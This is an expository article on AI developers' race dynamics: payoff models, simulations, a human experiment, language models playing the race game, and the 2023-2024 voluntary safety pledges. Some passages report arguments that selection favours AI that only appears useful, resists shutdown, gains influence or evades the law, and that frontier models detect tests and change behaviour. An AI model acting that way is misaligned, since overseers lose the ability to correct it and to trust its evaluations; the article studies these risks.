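# Cooperation between AI developers and governments as a counterweight to race pressures

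## Why AI developers race, and what cooperation would have to change

Companies and states competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) may each spend less on safety than they would all prefer. Developers of advanced AI and governments have tried several arrangements to prevent this. Companies have made public promises, let government bodies test their models before release and agreed to report accidents. Legislatures have made some of these practices legal duties, and some company leaders now call for slower development.

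The companies at the centre of the race are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train models at or near the highest existing capability. Their home governments regulate them but also want them to stay ahead of foreign competitors, and these aims conflict. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that the Trump administration, like other critics of AI regulation, cites the risk of losing ground to competitors. American officials usually have China in mind as the competitor.

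Race pressure is the incentive to move faster, or to spend less on safety, because a rival may get ahead. Believing that a rival is racing is enough to create this pressure, even if the belief is wrong. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

### Safety as a collective action problem

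Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out the problem in its now familiar form in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so they were describing their own organisation's incentives as well as its rivals'.

They argue that developing AI responsibly costs money. A careful developer has to pay for better data, testing and research into the social effects of its product, and sometimes has to delay or drop something that would have made money. Delay costs the most where being first is very profitable, because the first company to market can lock in users and secure scarce hardware and researchers. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs too. Once they all have, their relative positions are roughly the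 same as before, but their systems are riskier.

The race between AI developers is a collective action problem. All of them would gain if none skimped on safety, but each gains by skimping. Companies that all keep up a decent level of testing can still compete on everything else.

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not race each other to the bottom in the same way. The most plausible reason, according to Askell and colleagues, is that regulators, courts and customers have long made companies in established industries pay for their own failures. These forces are weaker with AI. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network for safety, and often the developer cannot do so reliably either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A large enough disaster would also exceed what any company could pay in damages, so the company has little financial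 reason to worry about the excess. Askell and colleagues say they are analysing a pessimistic scenario. It assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, though latecomers sometimes do better by copying the pioneer and learning from its market.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

How bad the problem is depends on the payoffs. Take two developers, A and B, each of which chooses to be careful (it tests fully, and delays release if the tests go badly) or fast (it skips whatever slows it down). The numbers below are invented for illustration. Higher is better, and A's payoff comes first. In a prisoner's dilemma they look like this:

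| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. Being fast is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by both being careful.

Now suppose that a developer that rushes while its rival is careful gets 2 instead of 4, and all other payoffs stay the same. The payoff might be lower because the developer's managers take the risk of an accident seriously, or because customers distrust a rushed product.

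| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A fast | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. A now does better by being careful if B is careful (a payoff of 3 rather than 2), but still does better by being fast if B is fast (1 rather than 0). The outcomes where both are careful and where both are fast are therefore stable, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

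Askell and colleagues state the condition exactly. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B being careful. A does better by being careful when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is A's payoff when both are careful, b when only A is careful, c when only B is careful, and d when neither is. In the assurance game this comes to 3p > 2p + (1 − p), so A will be careful once it thinks B more likely than not to be careful. In the prisoner's dilemma it comes to 3p > 4p + (1 − p), which reduces to 0 > 1. No value of p satisfies that, not even certainty.

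This difference matters a great deal when designing an agreement. In the assurance game, a promise that the rival believes, or an inspector whom both sides trust, can be enough to move both developers to the better outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by rushing even when it is sure its rival will hold back, so the payoffs have to change. With the numbers above, a penalty of more than 1 on any fast developer would be enough, because being careful would then give a higher payoff whatever the rival does. If the authorities catch only one fast developer in four, the penalty has to exceed 4.

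The same formula contains the five factors that Askell and colleagues list as favouring cooperation. A developer has more reason to be careful when it trusts its rival more (a higher p), gains more from both being careful (a higher a), suffers less from being careful alone (a higher b), gains less from rushing alone (a lower c), and fares worse when both rush (a lower d).

Real developers also compete more than once. A company that rushes this year can expect its rivals to retaliate next year, and that prospect can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something close to an assurance game. But rivals can retaliate only if they notice the rushing and have time to respond. Askell and colleagues point out that if AI advances very fast, the contest may resemble a single round, with no later chance to retaliate.

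Nobody can look up the real payoffs of racing, and people disagree about what game the racers are playing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) treats the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma. They argue instead that racing is not in a state's own interest, because it exposes that state to many dangers and makes its opponents much more likely to race. If they are right, part of the remedy is to correct mistaken beliefs about the payoffs, which is probably easier than changing the payoffs themselves.

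### Selection pressure

A payoff table treats the players and their products as fixed, but over time competition also determines which of them survive. Selection pressure is competition's tendency to spread the firms, practices and AI systems that win, whether or not anyone wants their traits.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks bases an argument about AI on three conditions for natural selection formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin. The first is variation, which exists because companies build many AI systems with different goals and limits for different customers. The second is retention, meaning that later versions resemble earlier ones, which happens because developers adapt old models, reuse data and imitate one another. The third is differential fitness, meaning that some variants spread faster than others, as happens whenever buyers adopt one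 system and drop another. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where Chrome gained users, Internet Explorer lost them, and Microsoft moved to a new browser that shares Chrome's underlying technology.

This process would favour useful AI systems, but also ones that merely seem useful, since seeming useful can sell a product just as well. A system that a company has built into its daily operations will outlast one that is easy to switch off, and systems that acquire resources and influence get more done for their owners. Loose rules are also an advantage, because an AI instructed not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one instructed never to break it. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, in the sense that they help a system spread at people's expense. They can arise without any person intending them, even if the system has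 no intentions of its own.

People under pressure may accept such systems knowing the risks. Hendrycks imagines a war in which decision-makers believe that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, but that defeat is certain if only the enemy does so. Rational commanders on both sides may take that gamble.

Hendrycks proposes several institutions to counter this. The most speculative is an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems, tied to humans, that would restrain any system trying to seize power. Hendrycks admits that it would fail if one system outmatched all the rest combined, and that it would be catastrophic if the members colluded against people. More conventionally, governments could approve AI systems before they enter service, as the US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. Hendrycks credits that regime with a 95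 per cent fall in American commercial aviation deaths over twenty years, but wants AI rules to come before disasters, whereas aviation rules were written in response to crashes. States could also limit risks by treaty, as they have done with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

One objection is that developers choose what they build. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare AI systems to domestic animals. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient dogs because breeders decide which animals reproduce. On this view, blind selection tends to produce selfishness, but developers do not select blindly. Competition does not have to make AI less safe either. Airlines compete hard, yet flying became much safer because passengers cared about safety and regulators insisted on it. Nuclear power also became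 safer over the decades.

Hendrycks had already argued that developers in a competitive market mostly choose what keeps them competitive, so their choices pass on the pressure and do little to block it.

The objection does seem to defeat the claim that competition produces selfish AI by default, but it is a much weaker answer to concerns about race pressure. Breeders get what they select for, and Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a military selecting for lethality would get lethal systems. A developer in a hurry selects for performance and for whatever looks safe in a test. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can frequently detect when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour, so a developer that chooses by test results may not be selecting the trait it intends to. Boudry and Friederich also grant that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, because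 it can go wrong in many more ways and its makers understand it less well. They agree with Hendrycks about why AI systems copying themselves without human supervision would be dangerous. Both papers use aviation as their example of competition without a collapse in safety, and in both accounts outside rules are a large part of the reason.

### The race to the top

Another reply to the pessimists is that competition can raise standards without much outside help. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks job candidates who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and competitors can adopt safety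 techniques once Anthropic publishes them.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, this would work if staff and customers worth more than 1 moved from the fast developer to the careful one whenever only one of them was careful. Suppose the shift is worth 2. The lone careful developer then gets 2 instead of 0, and the lone fast developer gets 2 instead of 4, so being careful becomes the better choice whatever the other does.

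The idea is coherent, but it is unclear whether staff and customers really move that much. The evidence is thin, consisting of an executive's recollections of recruiting at a company that gains from the story, and the practice in the example is identified only as "X". Candidates and customers can also reward only what they can see. They can read a published safety policy but may never learn that a company cut two weeks of internal testing. Amodei concedes that the race to the bottom is "very real", and that the pull toward safer practices works best for a company in the lead, which by leading also speeds up the whole field. The same essay proposes legislation, so Amodei evidently does not expect that pull to be enough.

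### What an arrangement can change

An arrangement between developers and governments can affect race pressure by changing the payoffs, the information available, or who is bound by the arrangement. Any particular arrangement can be judged by which of these it changes and how.

Fines, liability for damage and lost customers lower the payoff from rushing. Developers can also be rewarded for taking care, and Askell and colleagues suggest early access to the newest computing power as one reward. An arrangement that doesn't change payoffs should achieve little where developers face a true prisoner's dilemma and have no time for retaliation to work.

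Information includes test results, incident reports, inspections and anything else that lets one developer see what another is doing. In an assurance game, where each developer prefers to cooperate if the others do, information can bring about cooperation without any penalty. Where penalties exist, authorities can use it to identify whom to penalise. It can also change what developers believe about the risks of their own systems, and so the payoffs they expect.

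It is easy to overlook who an agreement covers. Even one with heavy penalties and good inspections may leave race pressure much as it was if the competitor that everyone fears has not joined. Two developers that trust each other completely are still in the position of a lone careful developer if a third is fast. A law can bind every company in a country whether or not it agrees, but Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can generally relocate with ease, so national rules may set off a competition between regulators. The problem is harder between states. Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country but struggles to do so beyond its borders.

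## Race models and experiments: when competitors cut safety and what makes pledges hold

The payoff tables above leave out how careful a developer chooses to be, how much speed it gains by taking less care, and how likely it is to cause a disaster. Several research groups have built models that include these factors. The models show which assumptions a conclusion about racing depends on, but they can't predict what a particular company will do. Researchers have also run one of these races as an experiment, first with people and then with AI systems.

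### How much rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, builds the AI. The AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, from 0 (nobody minds who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster and every team gets 0.

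Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n evenly matched teams that comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

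s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety therefore falls when there are more teams or more enmity. It rises with μ, because where ability varies widely a team gains little by skimping.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader only has to consider the gap Δ between itself and the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its safety at least Δ below the leader's. This is worthwhile whenever the leader's safety is above Δ/e, so the leader cuts its own safety to that level. A leader with a close rival therefore takes large risks. If teams know only their own capability, the weak teams take the risks instead.

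The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, a race is never more dangerous when teams know nothing about capabilities than when they know their own or everyone's. Knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, but only when both enmity and μ are low. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when μ is high and teams know only their own capability, because a larger field then makes it less likely that a weak, risk-taking team wins.

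The teams here learn who is ahead but nothing about who is being careful. They also choose only once, so none can respond to what the others do. The result therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier point that information helps developers cooperate. It is a reason to worry about publicising a close race, but a much weaker objection to sharing test results or incident reports.

### Which conduct spreads

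In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model two developers racing over W steps. In each round, a developer chooses to work safely, which costs c and moves it one step forward, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it s steps forward, where s is greater than 1. The two also split a small income b each round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a large prize B, which they split if they tie. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its earnings, and one that works unsafely half the time has a probability of p/2.

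To find out which strategies spread, Han and colleagues modelled a population of 100 such developers. From time to time, one developer compares its earnings with another's, and the more the other earns, the more likely the first is to copy its strategy. This creates a simple form of selection pressure in favor of strategies that earn more. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random.

In a short race the prize matters far more than the income along the way, so payoffs can be approximated from the prize alone. Two safe developers share the prize, B, after W rounds, which is worth B/2W per round to each. Two unsafe developers work s times as fast and finish after W/s rounds, but each keeps its share only if it avoids a setback, which has probability p, so each can expect (1 − p) × sB/2W per round. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids a setback, so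 it can expect (1 − p) × sB/W per round, while its safe rival gets almost nothing.

Developers as a group earn more by being safe when B/2W is greater than (1 − p) × sB/2W, which simplifies to

p > 1 − 1/s

Safety spreads under a stricter condition. In a large population, safe conduct is more likely than unsafe conduct to take over if it earns more in total against one opponent of each kind. That requires B/2W + 0 to exceed (1 − p) × (sB/W + sB/2W), or

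p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, s is 1.5 and the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues set the prize at 10,000 and the length of the short race at 100 steps. The table shows each developer's expected payoff per round under these values, excluding the small income earned during the race.

| Chance of setback p | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
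|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 0 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

When unsafe development has a 0.2 probability of causing a disaster, the developers earn more if all of them are unsafe, and unsafe conduct spreads. At a probability of 0.9, safe conduct is better for them and spreads. Han and colleagues call the range between 0.33 and 0.78 the dilemma zone, where safety would be better for all the developers but unsafe conduct takes over.

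The row for 0.6 is a prisoner's dilemma, while the row for 0.7 is an assurance game, because a developer facing a safe rival earns 50 by being safe and only 45 by being unsafe. Unsafe conduct still spreads in the assurance game, because a safe developer earns nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns something against either opponent. An assurance game can therefore end badly if developers copy whoever did well last time and cannot coordinate.

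More competitors make the problem worse. With five developers in each race, the lower threshold stays at 0.33 but the upper one rises to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which then wins the race.

Retaliation helps only if the race is long. Han and colleagues included a strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move. When the race is long enough for income earned along the way to outweigh the prize, developers using this strategy displace unsafe ones once p exceeds 0.25 (with b at 4, c at 1 and no monitoring). In the short race, the strategy makes almost no difference because an unsafe rival takes the prize anyway. This supports Askell and colleagues' worry that very fast progress would leave no time for retaliation to work.

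Han and colleagues also conclude that society should sometimes encourage risk-taking, as in the row for 0.2. That advice depends on their measuring welfare as the developers' average earnings. When they tested a version in which a setback also hurts the safe rival, the thresholds for the short race stayed the same, but only because a safe developer racing an unsafe one had almost nothing to lose. The model leaves out people outside the race. If an accident could hurt them, safety would be better for society at values of p well below 0.33.

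### Penalties for everyone, or only for broken pledges

Punishing unsafe work is the obvious remedy for the dilemma zone. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds developers that always work safely and slow down any rival they have seen working unsafely, which also slows them down somewhat. If the prize is large and the sanction stops the violator completely, safe conduct wins throughout the dilemma zone, even when the punisher has to stop as well.

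The same sanction suppresses unsafe work where p is low and the developers would have earned more by taking the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They found that rewards, which speed up safe developers, avoid it in several scenarios. A regulator could also avoid it by punishing unsafe work only in the dilemma zone, but would have to know p and s while the technology is still new.

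Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for a rule that works without that knowledge. Before each race, the two developers can pledge to work safely, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. A developer that pledges and then works unsafely faces a sanction from its partner or an outside institution, but one that openly declines to pledge may work unsafely without penalty.

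The sanction deters signers from breaking their word, but any incentive to sign comes from signers working unsafely too when a rival has refused. Using the figures in the table, two signers who keep their word earn 50 each. Any pair that includes a refuser earns what two unsafe developers earn, which is 60 each when p is 0.2 and 30 each when p is 0.6. Developers therefore do better by refusing in the first case and by signing in the second. Signing becomes the better choice when p rises above 0.33, which is also where safety becomes better for the developers as a group, and no regulator has to know p.

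In the full model, developers that openly refuse to sign are the most common type when risk is low. At intermediate risk, the most common type signs, keeps its word and punishes cheats. When risk is high, most developers work safely without signing. Enforcement by an institution gives similar results, though a weaker sanction leaves more unsafe work in the dilemma zone.

Whether punishment stops cheats depends on how much it slows them and how much it slows the punisher. In one case that Han and colleagues examined, punishment slows a cheat from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5 and the punisher from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher still wins the race. In another, punishing slows the punisher by a full step per round, bringing it to a halt. The cheat still reaches the prize, and some cheats survive in the population.

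The model also assumes that developers always notice unsafe work by the next round. Real developers do much of their work in private, and even a developer may not know how safe its own system is (see the previous section). The sanction in the model works by slowing development. A fine would have the same effect only if it were large enough to change who wins, and bad publicity might not slow a company at all.

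These pledges are also between only two parties, so a signer can be careful with one rival and reckless with another. A real company, however, trains one frontier model and competes with everyone at once. If a single serious rival refuses to sign, the signers have to choose between dropping their precautions and losing to it. Han and colleagues left pledges among larger groups to future work. The pledges that AI companies have made to governments so far also mostly lack what makes the modeled pledges hold, a reliable penalty for breaking them.

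### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in an AI race. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Software paired the participants, and each person played a company developing a technology.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe work moved a player forward one step and unsafe work one and a half. Unsafe work also paid more in each round. Each player earned 1 unit if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe, but if only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. When it ended, the player in front received 100 units, worth £2. But a player who won or tied could suffer a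 setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

These maximums lie in the three different ranges of the earlier model, so the theory implies mostly unsafe play at 10 and 60 per cent and mostly safe play at 90. But participants chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time in both other groups. At a maximum of 90 per cent, two players who were always unsafe could expect about 7 units each over a nine-round race, while two who were always safe would get 59 each.

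The data supported none of the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent made no measurable difference. Participants' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict how they played. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, played unsafely more often than the others, but only by a modest margin of about a third of a standard deviation.

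The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after seeing the data. The rival's previous move best predicted whether a player would make an unsafe choice. If the rival had just been unsafe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

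The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the most detailed regression, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only when both players had been safe in the previous round. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant without a control for the player's opening move. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the relation disappeared or reversed.

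The effect of the rival's move is more solid, though it too shrinks in the preregistered type of regression. The researchers also warn against treating these associations as causal, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race. Still, people who answer unsafe play with unsafe play are roughly the kind of players the pledge model requires. The experiment did not let them sign pledges or punish cheats, so it is unknown whether they would do both.

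### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven large language models play this race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 per cent of the time, close to the human figure of 56 per cent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

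Even a model whose average looked human did not play like a group of humans. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the games into eleven typical patterns of play, human players appeared in every one, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Humans and Claude Sonnet 5 reacted mainly to the rival's last move, but the gap between the players was a much better predictor of GPT-5-nano's moves than the rival's last move was. Two of these models also played in groups of three, four and five, and neither became steadily less safe as the group grew, although in theory competition among more developers should have that effect.

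A line of instruction could outweigh all of this. Pham and colleagues told some models about their company executive's attitude to risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's own measured attitudes to risk had predicted almost nothing.

It is also doubtful that every language model can follow the game. Pham and colleagues audited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The seven-model study is therefore poor evidence about how AI developers behave. It is more useful as a warning that when language models stand in for companies in simulations of AI policy, the results may depend mostly on the choice of model and the description of its role.

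### When profit-seeking firms would slow down

In the models so far, a developer can be careful or careless but cannot pause. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). They asked whether the firms would ever slow down without government intervention, purely to protect their profits.

A safety line, which stands for the state of safety research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a racing firm. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the line. When that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time, and the danger may grow as the firm gets further ahead of the line. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's,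 where α is larger than β. In this model, pacing means advancing together with the safety line.

The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur while firms race. (If the danger grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant rate.) When both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (α − β). If the hazard is below this figure, pacing cannot last, because either firm does better by racing. A firm that slows down alone while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g) × α. If the hazard is above this second figure, a firm does better by slowing down even when its rival races, so permanent racing is not stable. Between the two figures, both racing and pacing are stable.

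In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Measured in multiples of its starting profit rate, a firm can expect 0.400 if both pace from the safety line and 0.345 if both race, so both would rather pace. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340, so it races too. This is the assurance game again, so a believable agreement could be enough to get both to pace.

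Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. If the hazard is constant above the safety line, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both limits, and permanent racing would then no longer be stable at a hazard of 0.9. Once capabilities are far enough above the line, waiting for safety to catch up is no longer worthwhile, so the firms race even if they would have paced from an earlier starting point.

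The firms can keep each other pacing by simply threatening to race from then on if the other speeds up. The threat works only if the other firm finds out in time. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a delay between building a model internally and releasing it, during which the rival sees nothing. A firm can use the delay to build a lead that it keeps after its rival responds. Where both racing and pacing are stable, pacing lasts only if the delay is below a certain limit. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, the limit is about 0.6 of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability.

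In this model, knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer, the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found. The results differ because these firms can speed up later if a rival cheats, and that threat deters cheating. Teams that choose their safety level only once can use knowledge of a close rival only to decide how much risk to take. Real developers release AI systems repeatedly, so the model with repeated choices is probably the better guide, unless one advance could decide the race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor working inside a developer, could shorten the delay by reporting progress before release.

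The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. Because the modeled firms ignore that harm, a hazard too low to slow them may still be far higher than the public would accept, which is a reason to involve governments even where firms could reach an agreement by themselves.

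### Limits of the models

Most of these results concern two competitors. Calculations for larger groups by Han and colleagues suggest that two-player models are too optimistic, since one unsafe developer in five is enough to win the prize. These models also leave out partial agreements, in which some developers sign, others refuse, and the signers have to decide how far behind they are willing to fall. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but states have aims besides profit.

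The players in Han and colleagues' race also know the payoffs, so they agree on the chance of a setback and on how much speed unsafe work brings (s). Real developers may disagree about both. With s at 1.5, a developer that puts the chance of a setback at 0.3 believes that everyone gains from moving fast. One that puts it at 0.5 sees a dilemma that calls for an agreement, and one that puts it at 0.9 would be careful without an agreement. The models also assume either that safety only slows developers down or that it advances at a rate they cannot influence, so a developer can never invest in research that makes safe work faster.

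Low stakes are a problem for the human experiment in particular. Participants could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2, and a setback cost them only their winnings from the game and harmed nobody else. They raced against a stranger for about nine rounds and had no colleagues, regulators or customers to answer to. Executives with a company to lose might take fewer risks than these participants, or more if their investors expected them to win.

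## Safety pledges made to governments, 2023 to 2026

In the models above, developers keep their pledges because someone punishes those that break them. AI companies have made several sets of safety pledges to governments since 2023, but no law requires them to keep any of these pledges.

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In July, those four companies, together with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, made eight commitments. They promised to have staff and outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to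 protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. They agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-made sound and images, and publish what their models can do and where they fall short. The other two commitments, to study risks to society and to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, were looser.

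The companies said they would keep these pledges until regulations on the same issues came into force. Officials also treated the pledges as a first step, and the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. President Trump later rescinded the order Biden issued, but nobody revoked the pledges.

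The July text applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, and it listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the existing frontier. A company some way behind the frontier could therefore have signed without promising anything about its next model. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each signatory's own best model. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

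Sixteen companies, including some that had not signed the White House commitments, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating which levels of risk from its models it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not stay below those levels, a promise that the White House commitments did not include. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody else had the authority to decide whether it had crossed one.

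### How far companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories of the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 items, using the original wording, and gave each company a point for every item it had publicly shown it was fulfilling by the end of 2024. They counted only what the company itself had published, so leaks and press reports did not affect its score.

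Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-item combinations. They agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For instance, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams without explaining what that would involve. For that pledge, the researchers decided to look for a named team and evidence that it had adequate resources or the authority to act.

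The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 items, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each had 67. These six were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

The spread between items was even wider:

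| Promised action | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Join a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk listed in the pledge | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
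| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep. Describing what a model can do also advertises it, and Wang and colleagues attribute the full marks on that item to market forces. All sixteen companies met the forum item by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commitment on labelling AI-made content had the highest average, 92 per cent, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The other half averaged 84 per cent.

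Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only 17 per cent fits the scores they report for individual companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three items, and the other two companies that scored any points can have met only one each, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48.

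Sharing information with government matters more for race pressure, because a public body that has inside information on several developers could tell each one whether the others are being careful. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for this, by signing memoranda that gave the AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

The average score of 53 per cent was based on public evidence, so it does not show that companies broke almost half their promises. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish proof, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. In other respects the scoring was generous. A company earned a point for a constructive step even if the rest of its conduct worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, received credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although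 encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

It is harder to say whether the pledges changed anything, because Wang and colleagues could not compare the companies' conduct with what they would have done without signing. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, though both had more than fifteen months to publish evidence. The researchers suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's existing business practices. If so, the high scores reflect which companies signed first more than any effect of signing.

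Wang and colleagues also discuss an earlier review by Heikkilä in *MIT Technology Review* (2024), which relied on answers from six of the seven original signatories. Like their own study, it found more progress on technical work such as red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information. Neither study could look at company records, and the White House had not set up a way to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be precise, fit each signatory's business and allow the public to check them, for example through a report from each company six months after signing.

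### Safety limits that depend on rivals

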